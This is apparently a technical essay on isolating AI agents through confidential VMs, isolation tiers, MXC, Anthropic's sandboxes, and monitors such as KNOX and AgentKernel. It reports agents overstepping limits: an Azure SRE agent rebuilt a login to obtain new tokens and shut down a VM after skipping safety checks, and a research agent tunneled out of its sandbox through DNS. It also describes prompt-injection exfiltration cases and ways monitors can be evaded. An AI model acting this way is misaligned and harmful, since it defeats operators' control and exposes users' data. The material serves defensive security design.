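Payroll traffic is easier to disguise than a chatbot's because nobody is waiting to see the words appear. The supplier can turn off streaming, pad messages to a few fixed sizes and send all payments in one batch at a fixed time. This applies Lampson's 1973 idea of masking to network traffic, and it has the same drawback of extra traffic and delay.

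### Where the payroll data leaves protection

The CVM protects data only while the data is inside it. To pay one employee, the agent reads a record from disk, queries its model, creates a payslip, instructs the bank and e-mails the employee. Encryption can protect each transfer, but the protection at the other end varies.

| Destination | Who can read the data there | What the agent's owners can do |
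|---|---|---|
| Disk on the rented server | Nobody without the key, which stays in the CVM | Detect older copies with a trusted version counter |
| Model on an ordinary remote server | The server's operator | Replace names and account numbers with codes |
| Model in a remote TEE | Nobody outside the TEE, apart from leaks through side channels | Check the reports of both processor and graphics card |
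| Payslip converter running on the host | The firm's administrators and the hosting company | Move the converter into the CVM |
| Bank | The bank | Send only the fields needed for payment |
| Employee's mailbox | The mail provider, the employee and any agent with access to the mailbox | Send a notice and keep the payslip behind a login |

In the last row, the payslip may return to an agent on the same server. The assistant reads staff mail, so an attacker who captures the assistant could collect payslips from the mailboxes without accessing the payroll agent's memory.

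The supplier can keep the model's computation inside the CVM by running a small model on the main processor. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) measured about 11 seconds per request for an eight-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.4 seconds on a confidential graphics card. Eleven seconds is slow for a conversation, but a firm with 40 employees could process one request per employee in under eight minutes. The supplier would also have one fewer attestation report to check. However, the tokenizer would then run on the rented server, where the host can watch its memory accesses.

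Attestation cannot extend this protection to the bank. Even if the bank ran its payment software in a TEE, its staff would need to read transactions to investigate fraud and answer customers. Once the data reaches the bank, the firm has to rely on the bank's legal duties.

### Inspecting an agent that nobody can read

Confidential computing protects dishonest customers as well as honest ones. If a customer rents a CVM and uses an agent to break into other firms' computers, the hosting company can see the CVM's connections and shut it down, but cannot read the agent's prompts or plans to find out what it is doing. The firm has a similar problem if it suspects that the payroll agent is copying bank details.

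One option is to watch the agent's traffic from outside. *ANT* (2026) provides recordings for testing such methods, labeled for risky behavior, task type and individual steps such as tool calls. But this inspection relies on the same leaks that threaten the payroll data. If the supplier pads its messages to keep the hosting company from counting employees, it also makes misuse harder to detect. *Detecting Shadow AI* adds that traffic analysis gives only a probable answer and comes "uncomfortably close to the content" that such a tool should not examine.

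The alternative is to put the inspector inside the protected region and attest it along with the agent. Outsiders then learn, without reading the agent's memory, whether it followed agreed rules. Omega's policy engine and log already do part of this. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) develops the idea for regulators who want to test an AI system whose developer won't reveal the model's weights.

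KNOX runs on Intel TDX with a confidential GPU and divides the work between two models. The planner receives only the user's request and writes an ordered list of the expected tool calls. The system combines this list with the permitted system calls, the applicable privacy laws and the conditions for stopping. The executor then does the task and reads outside material, which may contain a prompt injection. Before each tool call, a monitor compares the proposed call with the plan and blocks it if the tool, its parameters or its position in the list differ. A separate language model checks whether a disclosure complies with privacy law.

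KNOX records every permitted or blocked action and links the records with a hash:

`cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, seqᵢ, mᵢ)`

Here `mᵢ` is the hash of record `i`, `seqᵢ` is its number and `cᵢ₋₁` is the previous record's value. As with AMD's launch measurement, any tampering changes the final value, which the hardware includes in a signed attestation report. A regulator can recompute the values and check them against the report without access to the server.

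Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with mock versions of 333 tools and three executor models. The monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan. Because it only checks for an exact match, this result mainly tests whether the monitor was implemented correctly. Some forbidden system calls came from inside a tool, where the monitor can't detect them. In a separate set of 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped 74%, and adding seccomp and Landlock stopped the rest. The privacy judge blocked all the unlawful disclosures by two of the executors but only 81.8% of those by the third. It also blocked 4% to 10% of lawful disclosures. The checks and attestation added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the overhead of the TEE itself.

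The exact plan would be awkward for payroll because the planner must fix every parameter before the executor reads the salary database, so it cannot know the amount of each transfer. Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX may block harmless actions, since a regulator can learn from the number of calls blocked during a test. A firm that needs to pay its staff would need looser rules, such as a range for each payment, which would let an attacker do more.

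The evidence also has gaps. The hardware report covers the software that started but does not directly show that the seccomp and Landlock filters for a particular request were installed. If the host kills the process, the run and its unfinished evidence disappear from memory. A developer who controls the host could therefore stop unfavorable tests and submit only the favorable ones. A regulator could make this harder by numbering the tests in advance and asking for an explanation of each missing result. The payroll supplier could mostly exclude denial of service from its threat model, but a host operator under inspection can use it to hide misconduct.

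The monitor also shares a CVM with the executor. KNOX's threat model is limited to an attacker who can only change the outside material that the executor reads, and Duddu and colleagues take both models from public sources they trust. But an agent that could exploit the guest's kernel might disable the monitor. Airlock protects better against this by running the supervisor in a separate CVM. Neither arrangement helps if an attacker can forge the attestation report, and Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that KNOX's guarantees depend on future hardware defenses against the recent memory-bus attacks.

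The record may also reveal private data. KNOX hides the model's weights from the regulator, but its records contain the actual tool calls, and a verifier needs their content to recompute the hashes. For the payroll agent, these would include names, amounts and account numbers. The firm is allowed to see them because they are its own data, but the hosting company is not. The monitor would have to produce a separate attested summary for the hosting company, for example one stating that the agent had contacted only the bank and its model provider. The hosting company would also have to require such a monitor in every CVM it rents out, because a customer planning to misuse the server would not install one voluntarily.

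## How an operating system assigns agents to tiers

The coding agent, the assistant and the payroll agent need different protection, so an operating system that offers several isolation tiers must decide which agent gets which. The tiers don't form a single ranking from a restricted process to a container, a microVM and finally a CVM, although people often picture them that way. The firm therefore can't simply give each agent the highest tier it can afford.

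### Testing the ladder

A tier's strength depends on which adversaries it stops, where an adversary means a party with a particular ability. If `S(t)` is the set of adversaries that tier `t` stops, then `t` is at least as strong as tier `u` when it stops everyone `u` stops:

`t ≥ u ⟺ S(u) ⊆ S(t)`

If each of two tiers stops an adversary that gets past the other, neither is stronger.

The table shows the results of this test for an agent on the rented server, assuming that every tier has the same file rules and that the host runs security software that looks for known malware.

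| Adversary | Restricted process | Container | MicroVM | CVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mistaken agent that deletes files outside its project | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| A runaway agent that uses up the server's memory | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| An agent with an exploit for the Linux kernel | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| An agent with an exploit for the virtual machine monitor | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
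| A captured agent that runs malware the host's security software knows | Stopped | Stopped | Usually not stopped | Not stopped |
| A host administrator who reads the agent's memory | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |

A container is at least as strong as a restricted process, but a microVM is not strictly stronger than a container. An attacker with an exploit for a virtual disk, such as the 2026 flaw in Cloud Hypervisor, can't use it on an agent in a container, because a container has no virtual disk. This exception disappears if the table sorts attackers by skill instead of by exploit. A monitor is far smaller than Linux, so anyone able to find a flaw in the monitor can probably find one in the kernel too. However, an attacker who copies an exploit from a published advisory doesn't need that skill, and the firm may not have updated its monitor.

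The firm can also run a container inside the microVM. The agent must then usually take over the guest kernel before it can send the monitor a malformed request, so the combination resists attackers who can exploit only the kernel or only the monitor.

Sorting attackers by skill doesn't help with malware detection. A CVM also shuts out honest administrators who are looking for malware, and even an ordinary virtual machine takes away some of this visibility. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that business customers asked why their security software couldn't inspect Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. Cowork ran in a virtual machine, which showed up in the software as one opaque process. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring.

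The ladder is therefore a reasonable guide to how hard it is for an agent to take over the host, but a poor guide to whether the host can spy on the agent or catch it misbehaving.

### Boundary and authority

Even a correct ordering of isolation boundaries does not show what the agent is permitted to do. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) compares five ways to run a coding agent on Linux: a separate physical machine, a separate user account, two kinds of container and a virtual machine. It lists each option's boundary and the agent's authority in different columns because it treats them as "separate dimensions, not security rankings".

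Nagashima's own system, KVM-Agent, combines a strong boundary with broad authority. It runs coding agents in an Ubuntu virtual machine, where they can act as administrator without a password. It shares no host folders, does not forward the user's ssh-agent and gives the guest no physical devices. But the guest has internet access and working tokens for services such as GitHub. Its firewall blocks connections to private network addresses by default, but an agent with administrator rights can switch it off.

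Suppose instead that the coding agent runs under an ordinary Linux account, with no administrator rights and no tokens. If it finds a kernel exploit, it can take over the host, whereas KVM-Agent would prevent the takeover. But if a hostile web page takes control of the agent, there is no GitHub token to steal, while an agent in KVM-Agent has a token it can use to alter the firm's code.

Nagashima's objection is sound, and it means that a tier alone cannot express how safe an agent is. The comparison needs both parts. An agent with boundary `t` and authority `A` is at least as safe as one with boundary `u` and authority `B` if

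`S(u) ⊆ S(t) and A ⊆ B`

Moving an agent to a stronger tier is a clear improvement only if its authority does not grow at the same time. In practice it often does, because people feel able to grant more authority when the boundary is stronger. Nagashima makes this exchange deliberately in KVM-Agent, accepting that a compromised guest exposes the project's code and credentials. The system is intended for researchers for whom keeping source code secret is not a main concern. They should give each project its own virtual machine, though the software doesn't enforce this. Nagashima's team has used KVM-Agent in four of its own projects but has not yet tested the network controls against a fully compromised guest.

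In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) proposes tiers of authority, distinct from isolation tiers, for agents that manage services on Kubernetes. An agent's permitted autonomy depends on the kind of action and where the agent takes it.

| Kind of action | Development | Staging (final testing) | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading logs | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
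| Propose a change for a person to review | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Make a change | Automatic | Notify a person | A person approves |
| Delete | A person approves | A person approves | Forbidden |

The scheme assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, so the checks take place outside it. A gateway between the agent and its tools examines the arguments of each call as well as the tool's name. The arguments matter because the same tool can set a shop's website to run on five machines or on none. The Kubernetes control software checks important changes again. This second check still works if the agent steals a token and bypasses the gateway. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements and supports the design with reasoning and four worked examples of attacks.

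The scheme also depends on people reading what they approve. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Microsoft had the same difficulty with an agent that operates cloud services. Jaloza (2026) explains in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that human review limited the agent's autonomy and permanent credentials increased the risk, so Microsoft moved control into the software around the model.

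### Microsoft's single policy for several boundaries

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) are the clearest example of an operating system offering agents a choice of tiers. The October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, states that "an agent cannot be its own security authority". A developer lists the files, network destinations and other resources an agent needs, and MXC translates the list into rules for the chosen boundary.

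The announcement's example is an agent that updates a website. The policy lets it change the site's code and read the production server's settings, but not edit those settings. The agent might reasonably plan to edit them as the quickest way to finish, and that could break the site. MXC should block the edit regardless of the model's output, because the agent cannot alter the policy.

Microsoft set out five boundaries in June 2026, and some are further along than others.

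| Boundary | Intended use | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Coding agents that must respond quickly | Generally available since October 2026 |
| Session isolation, with a separate account and desktop | Long tasks that run beside the user's own work | Experimental in June, on a preview build of Windows |
| MicroVM | Sensitive data or untrusted outside code | Experimental code in June; still a future option in October |
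| Linux containers | Tools written for Linux | Windows gained its own Linux containers in September; MXC support was experimental in June |
| Cloud PC, a Windows machine in Microsoft's cloud | Large groups of centrally managed agents | Generally available; Microsoft planned MXC support in June |

Session isolation protects against attacks that the usual ranking of isolation tiers omits. An agent on the user's desktop might imitate a password window, read the clipboard or send keystrokes to another program. Running the agent in a separate session blocks these attacks, even though both sessions share a kernel.

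In June, Microsoft warned developers not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary, because some generated policies were too permissive. It released version 1.0 of the software development kit for three programming platforms on 7 October. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) cautions that the descriptions of how well MXC enforces its policies come from Microsoft itself.

*Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw are among the agents that already support MXC, and that Claude Code should follow. Administrators will "soon" be able to manage MXC's process containers through Intune, Microsoft's service for controlling company computers. Intune can already disable Windows' new Linux containers or limit them to images from approved sources, according to *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (Pogorelec,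 2026).

A single policy format saves work, but it doesn't guarantee the same protection on every operating system. In June, MXC on Windows could not yet enforce a list of forbidden paths or filter network traffic by host, and MXC on macOS did not support a network proxy. An administrator who tested a policy on Linux therefore could not assume that it would work on a programmer's Windows or macOS laptop.

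Microsoft's categories also overlap. Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents and microVMs for agents that run untrusted outside code, but a coding agent that installs packages belongs in both groups. Microsoft chose the lighter boundary for coding agents because they need to respond quickly, but a malicious package is still just as dangerous to a shared kernel.

The cloud PC is another example of why authority needs its own entry. In June, Microsoft argued that a compromised agent would damage only a disposable machine. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) describes a preview that lets agents on these machines use applications inside a company's network, and a private preview of cloud PCs that persist between tasks. Both make the agent more useful, but they also give a compromised agent more to attack and may let an attacker remain after the task ends.

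### Three boundaries at Anthropic

Anthropic's account from May 2026 explains why three of its products have different boundaries.

The chat service claude.ai runs generated code in gVisor on Anthropic's servers and discards the files after each session. gVisor protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers' sessions from each other. The user's computer is not at risk because the code runs on Anthropic's servers.

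Claude Code runs on a programmer's machine, where it needs access to files and a shell. At first it asked permission for every write, command and network connection. When users began approving almost everything, Anthropic added a sandbox that uses the operating system's mechanisms. In the sandbox, the agent can read files and write inside its workspace, but it has no network access by default. The sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often.

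Cowork's typical user is an office worker who can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe, so asking for approval would add little protection. Anthropic therefore put the agent in a virtual machine that can access only its settings and the folder the user selects. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. The folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

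Anthropic concludes that isolation should match the user's ability to oversee the agent. It also describes three security failures, none of which involved breaking gVisor or a hypervisor.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the user agreed to trust a project. In the simplest case, a project's settings contained a command that ran automatically when Claude Code started. The boundary was sound but was applied too late, so Anthropic now delays reading these settings until the user agrees.

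In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a routine-looking prompt into Claude Code. One step was to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 trials. Because the instruction came from the user, little marked it as an attack. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access or outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft.

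The failure in Cowork involved an approved destination, Anthropic's own servers. Cowork has to contact them, so its proxy allowed all traffic to them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. A new proxy inside the virtual machine blocks this attack by accepting only requests that carry that machine's own session token, but an agent that took over the guest kernel might be able to get around a proxy located there.

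A stronger tier would not have stopped the Cowork upload, which happened inside a full virtual machine. It might have stopped the theft of credentials, because a virtual machine starts with none of the host's files and somebody has to share each folder with it. A process starts with access to everything its user can read, so the credentials folder is exposed if somebody forgets to forbid it.

Anthropic later moved Cowork's harness out of the virtual machine because the whole product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Tool servers on the user's computer now run outside it too. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. That is fair for generated code, but a tool server on the host can do whatever the user's account allows. Only part of the agent now runs in the virtual machine, so an operating system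 should assign a tier to each component instead of one to the whole agent.

### A rule for choosing

Giving the strongest boundaries to the agents with the highest overall risk scores can leave some agents underprotected, because a low value for one risk can cancel a high value for another. The payroll agent runs no unread code, which would lower its score, but this does not stop the hosting company from reading the salaries.

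A better rule starts from the adversaries. Let `R(a)` be the set that the boundary around agent `a` must stop. The system should choose the cheapest available tier `t` for which

`R(a) ⊆ S(t)`

Four facts about the agent determine this set and the limits on its authority.

- **Origin of the code.** If the agent runs programs that nobody has reviewed, the set must include an attacker with a kernel exploit. The same applies to any tool that opens complicated files from outsiders, because a malicious file can take over the program that reads it.
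- **Exposure to outside content.** If outsiders can put text before the model, the system should assume that an attacker controls the agent and can use all its tools.
- **Sensitivity of the data.** For each secret, the owner lists the parties that must not see it. If the host's operator is on the list, only a CVM will do.
- **Authority.** The administrator lists the damage a captured agent could do with its permissions. Isolation cannot prevent this damage, so the administrator must remove permissions or require approval.

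The code's origin and the data's sensitivity mostly determine the isolation boundary, while exposure and authority determine which permissions to withhold. To assess the latter two, Podala Narasimha uses a rule from Meta that a session becomes especially dangerous when it combines outside content, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate outward or change something. If the system removes any one of the three, an attacker can achieve less.

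The rule is stricter than Anthropic's and Microsoft's choices for coding agents. It would require a separate kernel for unreviewed programs, which Claude Code and coding agents under MXC's process isolation run on a shared kernel. A user's programming skill is a reason to trust some approvals, but it doesn't replace a separate kernel, because a programmer who approves installing a package has not read it. A better argument for Anthropic's choice is that many programmers already install untrusted packages several times a week on the same machine, so the agent adds less risk than it seems to, at least until it installs far more packages than the programmer would have.

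### The rule applied to the rented server

| | Coding agent | Assistant | Payroll agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the code | Generated or downloaded; nobody has read it | Fixed program, but it opens attachments from strangers | Fixed program from another supplier |
| Outside content | Packages and their documentation | Any e-mail or web page | Expense forms |
| Sensitive data, and who must not see it | Source code: outsiders | Staff mail: outsiders and other staff | Salaries and the secret prompt: the host's operator and outsiders |
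| Authority | Change the project | Read mail and write in the firm's name | Pay money from the firm's account |
| Boundary | MicroVM, or gVisor if the server can't run one | Container with its own account; attachments opened in a separate gVisor sandbox | CVM, with a supervisor in another CVM |
| Limits on authority | Proposes changes for review; no uploads; no credentials inside | Cannot search private mail and write to outsiders in the same session | Pays only listed accounts; a person approves each month's payments |

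The assistant is the hardest case, although its isolation boundary takes the fewest resources. It has all three dangerous properties because it reads strangers' messages, has access to private mail and can send letters. Requiring approval for every letter would soon lead to the inattention that Anthropic observed. Allowing replies only to known correspondents wouldn't help either, because an attacker becomes a known correspondent by writing to the firm.

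The firm can divide the work into two kinds of session. When the assistant answers an outsider, it can read only the correspondence with that person. When it searches an employee's whole mailbox, it can write only to that employee, and the program that displays the answer must not fetch any web addresses in the answer, because that would still leave the session open to an attack like EchoLeak.

Human approval suits the payroll agent better. One request a month is rare enough to get attention, and an accountant can compare the total with the previous month's.

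Small changes to an agent can change its tier. If the assistant were given a shell, for example, it would need the same boundary as the coding agent. If the firm had written the payroll agent itself and trusted the hosting company and its own administrators, the agent would not need a CVM, although the salaries would be just as sensitive. The operating system should therefore apply the rule again whenever an agent gains a tool, a data source or a new owner.

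### Sub-agents

Many agents start sub-agents to handle part of a task. The simplest policy gives a sub-agent its parent's tier and permissions, so that the parent can't escape its limits by delegating. But the sub-agent then gets permissions it may not need. For example, if the coding agent starts a sub-agent to summarise an error log, the sub-agent doesn't need permission to change the source code. A better policy lets the parent pass on only some of its permissions.

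This policy causes difficulty when a sub-agent needs something its parent lacks. Suppose the coding agent cannot browse the web but needs to look up an error message there. If it could create a sub-agent with web access, it could leak source code by telling the sub-agent to include it in a search. The request should go to the operating system, which can start a separate research agent with its own policy and limit what the coding agent may send to it.

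Anthropic notes that a sub-agent can shield its parent by reading untrusted material and returning only structured facts. However, if the parent trusts the sub-agent's answer more than it would trust the original web page, an injected instruction becomes more persuasive by passing through the sub-agent. The operating system should label the answer as outside content, whichever agent delivers it.

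In Nagashima's system, an agent in one virtual machine can send builds and tests to worker machines, where it has full administrator rights. The recommended network rules let this managing agent connect to the workers but stop the workers from opening connections to it. Nagashima warns that an attacker who takes over the manager can also control its workers, so all of them should serve one project. A worker can still influence the manager despite the network rules, because its test results enter the manager's context and a malicious test can print an instruction.

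### Messages between tiers

Allowing agents to message each other can make a correct tier assignment wrong, even if no isolation boundary changes. Suppose a firm lets the assistant forward employees' questions about their pay to the payroll agent. An attacker who takes over the assistant through an e-mail can now send text to the payroll agent, which previously read only expense forms. The payroll agent's CVM is still intact and its attestation reports are valid.

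The replies cause the opposite problem. When the payroll agent sends a salary to the assistant, the figure leaves the CVM and enters a container whose memory the hosting company can read.

The operating system can find such routes by passing labels along the permitted connections:

- An agent is exposed if it reads outside content or receives free text from an exposed agent.
- An agent holds sensitive data if it reads that data directly or receives free text from an agent that holds it.

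The system repeats both steps until no label changes, then applies the assignment rule to the final labels. In a shared chat room like the one Perot and Chen built, one exposed agent makes every other agent exposed, and one agent that holds salary data makes every other agent a possible holder of it. All of them would then need as much protection as the agent that needs the most.

Restricting the messages usually takes fewer resources. The assistant could send the payroll agent only an employee number and a month, and receive only a notice that the payslip is available behind a login. An attacker has little room to put an instruction in a number, but the payroll agent must still check that the number belongs to the employee who asked. Podala Narasimha suggests a similar division between a reader that handles untrusted text but has no outside network access, and a planner that acts but never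 sees the raw text.

### When the machine lacks the requested tier

An agent may request a boundary that the machine can't provide. The June version of MXC required at least the 24H2 release of Windows 11 for process isolation and a newer preview build for session isolation. Podala Narasimha finds similar gaps among the large cloud providers' Kubernetes services. Google offers managed gVisor, and Microsoft offers managed lightweight virtual machines. Amazon has no managed sandbox of either kind, so its customers must install and update their own.

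The system can refuse to start the agent, move it to another machine or substitute a different tier. Substitution is safe only if the replacement stops every adversary in `R(a)`. gVisor can therefore replace the coding agent's microVM, but an ordinary container cannot, even though it may be the nearest tier. The system must also check that the replacement can enforce the whole policy. A boundary that cannot enforce the list of permitted websites would leave the agent with more authority than the administrator intended.

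If no available tier is sufficient, the administrator can sometimes rule out some adversaries by giving the agent less to do. Without permission to run programs, the coding agent could still read source code and propose changes from inside a container, and a separate machine could run the tests. Refusing to run an agent is safer than automatically downgrading its tier, but it can leave users with nothing. Anthropic moved Cowork's harness out of the virtual machine because failed starts had this effect. A harness that can report the failure, but can't run code until the isolation boundary is ready, avoids most of this problem.

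For a microVM, the firm can rely on the host's record of which tier it supplied, because the firm trusts the host. The payroll supplier relies on attestation instead. If no valid attestation report arrives, the supplier withholds the secret prompt and the disk key, so an agent that starts anyway can't leak them.

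## Harmful actions that isolation permits

In EchoLeak and the Cowork upload, researchers got private files out without breaking an isolation boundary. Both cases fit a general argument:

1. An agent needs some authority to be useful.
2. Text that an attacker puts in front of the model can direct that authority.
3. Every system call that results is one the agent may make.
4. Therefore no isolation boundary stops the harm.

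### The forwarded payroll file

Suppose the firm's accountant keeps the June payroll file in her mailbox, and the assistant has permission to read that mailbox and send mail. An attacker posing as the firm's auditors emails her and asks her to send the file to a new address. The assistant reads the email, opens the file and forwards it. The kernel observes one file read and one encrypted connection to the mail provider. The assistant makes the same system calls when it sends the file to the real auditors.

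The assistant needs authority, but it rarely has to read private mail and write to outsiders in the same session. If the firm divides the assistant's work into two kinds of session, as suggested earlier, an assistant answering an outsider can't open the payroll file. But the accountant can then no longer ask the assistant to send that file to the auditors, because the task requires both permissions at once.

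Whether injected text can direct the assistant depends partly on the model. Anthropic reports that in Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming, a test of resistance to prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Those rates are low, but anyone can send the assistant 100 e-mails. The forged letter is also harder to recognize than most injections because it reads like ordinary business, and a new employee might forward the file too.

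The claim about system calls is true only of rules that the kernel can enforce. Those rules can specify files and network addresses, but the message recipient's address is inside the encrypted connection. The program that assembles the message has access to both the recipient's address and the attachment, so it could block the message. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of an agent handling gym reservations that was restricted in which service it could call but not in whose reservation it could change.

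Anthropic drew the same lesson from the Cowork upload. Its engineers had thought of the list of approved sites as a filter on destinations, but they now regard each entry as permission for everything the agent can do at that site. The argument therefore holds for any boundary that controls only what an agent can reach. Software that examines the action itself might still be able to stop the harm.

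### AgentKernel

Semantic mediation means checking an agent's intended actions, messages and memories, as opposed to its system calls. Zou and colleagues designed AgentKernel, presented in September 2026, as a mandatory layer of this kind. An agent can reach its model, tools and stored memory only through three adapters that AgentKernel controls. The checks run outside the model's context, so an injected instruction can't rewrite them. The design's four parts are identity, perception, cognition and execution.

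Each agent has a signed identity card that names its developer, code, operator and place of deployment, and sets an upper limit on its permissions. AgentKernel keeps the matching private key, so a captured agent can't copy it. A sub-agent's limit must lie within its parent's. These checks don't prevent the payroll leak, because the assistant really is the firm's assistant.

The perception part labels everything the agent reads with its source and a trust level. Fixed rules check for known attacks, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. A small language model then checks for subtler manipulation, and a final check covers attacks spread over several messages. The forged letter would get a low trust level as outside mail, but it could easily pass the filters because it contains no suspicious command.

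Cognition covers the agent's memory. AgentKernel labels each memory according to the sources that support it. Suppose a session includes a trusted public preference, a trusted private e-mail and an untrusted public web page. A simple system would label every memory from that session both secret and untrusted, making most of them unusable. With AgentKernel's labels, the payroll figures should stay secret even if the assistant recalls them weeks later.

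In the execution part, fixed rules check each tool call, and unclear cases go to another language model or a person. Afterwards, AgentKernel compares what the agent did with what it had planned. Before a tool starts, AgentKernel uses eBPF to give the host's kernel a list of the files and network addresses that the tool, and any program it starts, may use. This would stop a document converter that secretly opened its own connection, but it would let the forwarded payroll file through, because the assistant needs the same file and mail provider to write to the real auditors.

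Only a rule above the kernel can catch the leak. Using labels like AgentKernel's, the firm could write:

`allow send(m, r) ⟺ L(m) ⊆ C(r)`

Here `L(m)` is the set of sensitivity labels on everything that went into message `m`, and `C(r)` is the set of labels that recipient `r` may receive. The file has the label "payroll". The new address, unlike the auditors' known address, may not receive payroll data, so the system blocks the message however convincing the letter was.

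AgentKernel is still a proposal. Zou and colleagues report no measurements of its speed or its resistance to attack, and they leave formal proofs to later publications. They compare it with six existing systems on 15 points, but they are comparing its planned features with the actual features of released software.

### Intents in place of files and connections

AgentKernel puts checks in front of ordinary tools. *AgenticOS*, a design published in June 2026 by a team mostly from Tencent, removes those tools instead. An agent can't open a file, create a network connection or start a program directly. It must request a defined operation, called an intent, such as `ReadDeclaredDoc`, `FetchJSON` or `SendMessage`.

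Before starting, the agent submits a manifest of the documents, sites, tools and recipients its task requires. A builder program then generates an interface with only the operations needed to use them. If the manifest doesn't mention the network, the agent's environment contains no code for making a connection. When the agent calls `SendMessage`, a policy layer checks the request against the manifest. A separate gateway then carries it out, using credentials the agent never receives.

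If the manifest listed only the auditors' known address, the assistant could not send the file to the attacker. But the manifest of an assistant that answers letters from the public can't list every recipient in advance. Once the manifest allows replies to anyone, the assistant can leak the payroll file by calling `ReadDeclaredDoc` and then `SendMessage`. The manifest permits both operations, so the argument from permitted actions applies to intents as it did to system calls. *AgenticOS* acknowledges that harmless operations can combine into a leak. It proposes tracking labels from input to output, analyzing the possible paths between them and requiring human approval for risky paths.

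The coding agent would be harder to move to AgenticOS, because existing Linux software can't run there unmodified. AgenticOS offers operations such as `RunUnitTest`, but a unit test can contain any program, so the system would still need to run the test inside a microVM or similar boundary. AgenticOS is a conceptual architecture, with no implementation or measurements.

### Credentials outside the agent's boundary

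Work on keeping credentials away from the agent is further along and has produced working software. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system from October that runs each job in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. The microVM can communicate only with a program on the host.

Suppose the coding agent needs a token to read the firm's repositories on GitHub. The firm gives the token to the host program and restricts its use to `api.github.com` and to the part of a web request that normally carries login details. The agent inside the microVM finds only a placeholder, much like the fake credentials in Airlock.

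The agent puts the placeholder in its request and sends it to a proxy on the host. The proxy checks the destination and requests a decision from a separate program, the signer, which records and signs its decision. If the signer approves, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request. The proxy blocks any request to that site that has the placeholder in the wrong place, and it removes the token from any reply. If the agent sends the placeholder to another permitted site, the recipient gets a useless string.

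The missing network card also blocks a way out of the sandbox that filters can overlook. Ghosh cites OpenAI's report that a research agent tunneled out of its sandbox through DNS, the system that translates site names into network addresses. In Tracekit Box, the host looks up the addresses, so the agent can't hide data in DNS requests.

The agent returns its code changes as a patch, and the signer must allow every file before the host writes any of them. Files that can run automatically, such as the instructions for a project's automated tests, need separate consent. The patch can't change the folder where Git normally keeps its hooks, so the hook attack on a shared project folder would fail.

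Ghosh's 13 end-to-end checks all passed, including checks that a real token reached its permitted site and that the proxy blocked a misplaced placeholder. Tests with large numbers of malformed inputs found nine flaws, all since fixed. The worst flaw allowed an oddly written request to pass the proxy's check while naming a different site. The proxy would then add the real credential, which could have leaked if a server forwarded the request to the named site. All the attacks were scripted, and nobody has yet tested the system with a capable agent trying to escape. Ghosh doesn't report how much the checks slow a job down.

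Tracekit Box controls who an agent communicates with, but not what it sends them. If the assistant ran in Tracekit Box, the proxy would add the mail credential to the request that forwards the payroll file. The attacker would get the file but not the credential, so they couldn't log in to the mailbox later from their own computer.

### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft uses a narrower kind of placeholder for Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation, such as pushing one branch to one repository, whereas Tracekit Box's works for any permitted request to the site during a job. A proxy outside the agent's microVM exchanges Microsoft's placeholder for a short-lived credential.

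Microsoft's *Security overview* describes a weaker arrangement, in which a separate service gives the tool's own process a short-lived token. Some of these tokens last about an hour, so a hostile program that could read the tool's memory might use one until it expired. The two accounts may describe different versions of the product.

Microsoft's engineers changed the design after four incidents, described in August 2026, none of which involved an attacker.

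| What the agent did | Microsoft's response | Progress in August |
|---|---|---|
| When its GitHub token expired, read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, got a researcher to complete it and saved the new tokens | Moved the harness and the credentials out of the agent's reach | In use |
| Sent a test screenshot to a free public service that reads text in images | Blocked network access except to approved sites | In use |
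| Found a customer's credential, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it | Removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it | Internal pilot |
| Shut down a virtual machine after completing only three of five safety checks | A guard outside the agent assesses the operation, its target and the evidence for it | Still being built |

The shutdown shows that a permitted action can do harm even without injected text. The logging service failed during the checks, and the agent relied on its memory of a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe. The agent had a valid credential and the authority to shut machines down, so a better isolation boundary would not have prevented the harm.

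Microsoft finished the controls that limit what the agent can reach, but not those that assess content or evidence. Until those are ready, a person must approve every change, and the system blocks deletions. This is safe, but restarting a test machine requires the same approval as shutting down an important one. Microsoft gives no figures for how often its controls stop harmful actions or block useful ones.

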